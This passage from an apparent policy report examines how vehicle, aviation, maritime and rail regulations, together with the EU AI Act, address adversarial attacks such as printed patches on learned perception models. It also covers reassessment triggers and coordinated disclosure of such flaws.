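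ISO/SAE 21434, the standard behind the TARA, is voluntary, and the regulation cites it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. It has more influence in practice, since UN officials updated their guidance on the regulation in 2022 to reflect the published standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A team can apply the standard's method to a learned model, but the standard does not explain how to attack the model in a test. Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine standards and laws with their list of five weaknesses of neural networks, and marked ISO/SAE 21434 as covering only one.

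Two other voluntary documents address learned models directly, although they are mainly about safety. Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive of the nine on machine-learning risks. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. UL 4600 mentions adversarial weaknesses and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously, so the shuttle team could reuse much of its assurance case for UL 4600. Pavlitska and colleagues date both documents to 2022, but ISO/PAS 8800 was first published in 2024 and the third edition of UL 4600 in 2023.

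| Document | Status | Edition | Learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Law in countries that apply it | 2021, with amendments to January 2025 | Not mentioned |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, but widely used to support approval | First, 2021 | General method only |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | First, 2024 | Main subject |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Third, 2023 | Included, with adversarial weaknesses |

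The documents that say most about learned models are therefore the ones a maker is free to ignore.

### Why the EU AI Act does not close the gap

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. However, the article does not apply directly to the shuttle.

The reason is Section B of the Act's first annex, which lists older EU laws with their own approval procedures, including those for motor vehicles, railways, marine equipment and civil aviation. As amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act has only a few articles that apply to high-risk AI in products covered by these laws, and Article 15 is not one of them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the same wording.

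According to the amendments' preamble, the older laws are expected to adopt requirements equivalent to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but it gives no date for vehicles. For machinery, which the amendments moved into Section B, the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to write equivalent rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

Vehicles remain exempt from most of the Act's high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from ERTICO, a partnership that promotes intelligent transport, gives August 2028 as the start of these duties for vehicle safety components, but that date is correct only for high-risk AI in products generally. A shuttle maker should watch for changes to vehicle approval law instead. The Act will apply sooner and more directly to the city if it uses AI as a safety component in traffic management, for which ERTICO gives a start date of December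 2027.

Under the amendments in force since 27 July 2026, member states may now allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check it against Articles 8 to 15. A state must first adopt detailed rules and notify the Commission. The shuttle's maker could use such a test to measure how well the sign reader withstands patches before vehicle law requires it.

### Rules for trains, ships and aircraft

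Aviation has made the most progress towards rules for learned models. The AI Act requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules, and the 2026 amendments extend this duty to more parts of aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). They build on guidance from 2024 that developers should define a model's operational design domain and show that the training data represent it.

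A proposal is not binding, so the developer of a runway detector still has to agree with EASA on what evidence is acceptable. Since February 2026, separate EU rules known as Part-IS have required airlines and many other aviation organisations to manage information security. These rules cover how an organisation handles risk but set no test for a runway detector.

The main classification societies, which inspect ships and set technical rules for them, require cyber resilience in ships contracted for construction since July 2024. Their requirements, UR E26 and UR E27, cover networks and onboard computer systems in general. The International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships for May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032.

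The voluntary European specification for railway cybersecurity, CLC/TS 50701, deals with control and communication systems, so a team that wanted to test an obstacle detector against adversarial examples would need its own method. The team could reuse the shuttle's chain of evidence but would need a different requirement. For the train in the earlier example, that might be detecting a car on the track at 550 metres.

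### What reopens an assessment

The patch's assurance case holds only within its stated limits. If a limit changes, the team has to repeat the tests that depended on it.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every stored attack, and a new patch designed for the new version |
| New sensor | The attack surfaces and the track tests, since a sharper camera may detect both the sign and the patch from farther away |
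| New route | Stopping distances, junctions and the procedure for temporary signs |
| Published attack | The feasibility rating, followed by a test on the shuttle |
| Incident or missing shuttle computer | Every rating that relied on the model's secrecy |

UNECE requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of any modification that affects a vehicle's cyber security performance or the approval documents. The authority can accept the change or ask for more tests. A manufacturer should therefore report retraining the shuttle's sign reader, because retraining makes the earlier patch test results obsolete and those results are part of the approval documents. The manufacturer might think the change too minor to report because the shuttle's wiring and connections stay the same.

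If a new route leaves the vehicle and its approval documents unchanged, the approval rules might not require a new assessment, even if the route has twice as many roadworks. The city could require one in its contract with the operator.

Makers must also monitor vehicles on the road, respond to new threats "within a reasonable timeframe" and report at least once a year. The regulation doesn't define "reasonable". If somebody published a working adversarial patch, three months might be a reasonable time to retrain and test the model, but the shuttles would pass the sign more than 8,600 times in that period. The maker would need to impose a temporary restriction on the day the patch was published.

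Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, warns that a threat model may be obsolete by the time a team finishes updating it, and suggests generating threat models continuously while the system runs. Software could do part of this for the shuttle by running every stored attack on each new AI model overnight, but it could not detect that a utility company has started using its own signs.

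Some questions about what happens after approval remain open. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists French proposals from early 2026 on vehicles modified after approval. These could matter to a company that adds cameras and driving software to another maker's van. Another document on GlobalAutoRegs covers the question of which authority oversees a maker's duties after production ends. A shuttle may run for years after that, while attacks on its AI model continue to improve.

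### Disclosing a fault in a trained model

An outside researcher may find the patch first. In ordinary software, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they warn the maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before making it public. Spring and colleagues observe that researchers who attack machine-learning models usually publish without warning anyone.

The researcher may not know whom to warn. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known object detectors. Developers have released many versions of both detectors, and nobody keeps a list of the products that contain them. Likewise, if the shuttle's model was based on a public one, the patch might work on a delivery robot made by a company that neither the researcher nor the shuttle's maker has heard of.

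The maker can't correct a trained model line by line, but it can retrain the model, and there is a precedent for treating retraining as a repair. Apple reported a flaw (CVE-2019-8760) in Face ID, its face-recognition system, and described the fix as improving the machine-learning models. Apple released no details, so outsiders could not judge whether the new models resisted similar attacks.

Security teams distinguish a fix, which removes a vulnerability, from a mitigation, which reduces its impact. To mitigate a vulnerability in a trained model, Spring and colleagues suggest changing the surroundings, the sensor, or the software before or after the model, or adding a separate monitor. The shuttle's maker could apply two such mitigations immediately by limiting speed near roadworks and asking the city to inspect temporary signs.

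Severity scores are a poor guide to how urgently the maker should act. Spring and colleagues used CVSS to score the general weakness of learned classifiers and got the maximum of 10.0, because CVSS assumes a reasonable worst case and an algorithm can be part of almost any system. By contrast, the part of CVSS that rates feasibility gave the shuttle's patch the lowest rating. The advisory should describe what the vehicle does and not rely on either score.

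The public advisory should name the affected software versions, the conditions in which the attack works and the mitigations. It should leave out the printable pattern at first so that nobody can copy it. Other researchers then can't use the pattern to check the retrained model, but the maker could give it to the approval authority and a few independent laboratories. The maker could also warn the model's supplier, who is best placed to identify other customers.

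Withholding a product's name is harder to justify once a mitigation exists. The researchers who tested four commercial cars kept the brands secret. This made it harder for attackers to choose a target, but it also left owners of the one car whose stop-sign recognition failed with no way of knowing that their car was affected.

### Whether approval rewards paperwork

Critics of security approval can point to the text of Regulation 155, under which the authority checks the maker's measures through documents and then tests a sample of them on a vehicle. According to UNECE, these tests must verify that the maker "has implemented the cyber security measures they have documented". A shuttle with a retrained model could pass even if a new patch still worked in 9 of 30 approaches, because the maker did retrain the model as documented.

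The choice of tests creates a second problem. The authority's sampling must focus on the risks that the maker's own assessment rated as high, although it may include others. The team rated the patch's risk as either 5 or 2, depending on which of the standard's methods it used. A maker that chose the lenient method could therefore steer the authority away from the patch without hiding anything.

The regulation partly addresses this. Makers must test whether their protections are effective, and the authority must refuse approval if that testing was insufficient. Authorities must also tell each other how they assess makers and what minimum performance they accept, which should make it harder for a maker to seek out a lenient authority. But the maker still designs most of the tests, and the regulation does not require anyone to try an adaptive attack on a learned model.

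Assessment would be worse without the documents, because a result of 9 in 30 means little unless the reader knows the model version, the weather, the attacker's knowledge and whether the stop was on the map. The record also showed that two temporary signs in 40 were missing from the map, which driving past correctly mapped signs would not have shown.

Outsiders can rarely make such checks because organisations seldom share their threat models. Czekster attributes this mainly to fear of exposing weaknesses to attackers and competitors. The fear is reasonable, but it leaves the public dependent on the authority's judgement. The authority could reduce that dependence by hiring a team with no stake in the result to design a new patch for each major model version. It could then publish how often the shuttle stopped but keep the patch's pattern secret.
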